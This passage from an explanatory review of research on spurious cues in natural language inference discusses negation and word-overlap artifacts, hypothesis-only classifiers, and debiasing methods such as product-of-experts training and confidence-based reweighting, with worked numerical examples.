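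Negation in NLI is hard to classify by that standard. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, distinguish two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if the word were replaced. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the word to an example with a different label would produce the label in question. A director's name in a film review scores low on both. Negation words in NLI often score high on necessity but low on sufficiency. For example, if the premise describes a growing difference and the hypothesis is that it "will not grow", a reader needs the "not" to label the pair correctly, but "not" alone doesn't determine the label.

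A model that ignored negation words would be worse at the task, and Joshi and colleagues found that removing such features from a model's internal representation significantly hurt its performance. This makes it harder to interpret Izmailov and colleagues' finding that negation words were harder to detect from DeBERTa-large's features than from those of smaller models. The larger model might have learned to depend less on the cue, or it might have kept less of the information it needs.

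Tests of necessary features also have to change the rest of the example, which introduces new difficulties. Joshi and colleagues show this with word overlap. On HANS, the gap between accuracy on entailed and non-entailed pairs was 86 points for BERT-base and 44 for RoBERTa-large. On MultiNLI pairs with roughly 80 percent overlap or more, the gaps were 14 and 3.5 points. The stronger model relies less on overlap by either test, but the problem looks much more serious on HANS. Testing for an unnamed cue would raise the same difficulty, and researchers also wouldn't know what to hold fixed.

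### Training against cues without naming them

Some training methods try to remove cues without a list of them. Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, started from the idea that a model can't ignore the premise if its task is to predict the premise. By the rules of probability, with *P* for the premise, *H* for the hypothesis and *y* for the label:

p(P | y, H) = p(y | P, H) · p(P | H) / p(y | H)

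The denominator is the probability of the label given only the hypothesis, which a hypothesis-only classifier estimates. Dividing by it penalises a label that the hypothesis already makes likely, whichever cue is responsible. One of their two methods trains such a classifier alongside the main model and pushes the main model to remove the information the classifier uses. They tested this on InferSent, which predates BERT. After training on SNLI, InferSent scored higher with this method than with ordinary training on nine of 12 other test sets, mostly by less than two points, but 1.75 points lower on SNLI's own hard subset.

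A product of experts applies a similar idea to two separate models. A weak model, trained first, gives each label a probability b(y), and the main model gives it m(y). During training, the two are multiplied:

combined(y) = b(y) · m(y) / Σ_{y′} b(y′) · m(y′)

Training adjusts only the main model so that the combined answer is right, and researchers use the main model alone at test time. Suppose the weak model is given "Nobody is in the corridor" and assigns a probability of 0.90 to contradiction and 0.05 to each of the other labels. The main model hasn't learned anything yet and gives each label 1/3. The "push" below is the size of the correction to the main model's score for the correct label, and it equals one minus that label's probability.

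| Correct label | Push in ordinary training | Push in a product of experts |
|---|---|---|
| contradiction | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| entailment | 0.67 | 0.95 |

The main model learns little from examples whose labels the cue already predicts and more from the counterexamples. If the combination learns the true probabilities, the main model's m(y) is proportional to p(y | P, H) / b(y), which has the same form as Belinkov and colleagues' equation.

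In *Learning from others' mistakes*, Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020) trained a model to rely less on a dataset's biases without specifying those biases in advance. They observed that models with limited capacity mainly learn to exploit such biases, so they used the errors of a limited-capacity model to guide the main one. This improved results on data unlike the training set.

The success of this method suggests that many damaging shortcuts are easy to learn, but it provides little evidence about cues that only a large model could find. Suppose hypotheses with some subtle cue are neutral 60 percent of the time, and the weak model can't detect the cue, so it gives each label a probability of 1/3. Dividing by three equal numbers leaves the relative probabilities of the labels unchanged, so the main model can still learn the cue in full. A larger weak model that had learned the 60 percent rate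 would cancel the cue.

If the weak model sees both sentences, making it larger also teaches it more of the real task, and the division then penalises the main model for reasoning correctly. A hypothesis-only weak model mostly avoids this problem because it can't compare the sentences, whatever its size. Training the same main model against hypothesis-only models of increasing size would show whether the larger ones learn additional biases worth removing.

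The most recent study has a different design from its name. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* used ELECTRA-small, with 14 million parameters, for both models. It doesn't multiply their probabilities. It gives each SNLI training example a weight that falls as the hypothesis-only model's confidence *c* rises:

weight = 1 / (c^1.5 + ε)

Here ε is a small constant. The weight depends on how confident the hypothesis-only model is, not on whether it is right. An entailed hypothesis with "nobody" therefore loses weight along with the contradictions, whereas a true product of experts would give it more weight.

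The method barely changed test accuracy, which went from 89.3 to 89.1 percent, while the share of answers that matched the hypothesis-only model's fell from 49.9 to 45.0 percent. That drop is more substantial than it looks, because even a perfect model would match the hypothesis-only model whenever that model was right. The paper gives the hypothesis-only model's accuracy as 45.8 percent in one place and 57.7 in another. The 57.7 figure can't be correct for the same test set, because a model that accurate would have to agree with the new model on at least 46.8 percent of examples. If the 45.8 figure is correct, the new model agrees with the hypothesis-only model about as often as a perfect model would.

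On 150 test examples with both negation and high word overlap, accuracy rose from 78.9 to 82.7 percent, a difference of about six examples. The hypothesis-only model was also only 45.8 percent accurate, far below fastText's 67 percent. It must have missed many of the simple cues, so the training could not remove those cues, let alone subtler ones.
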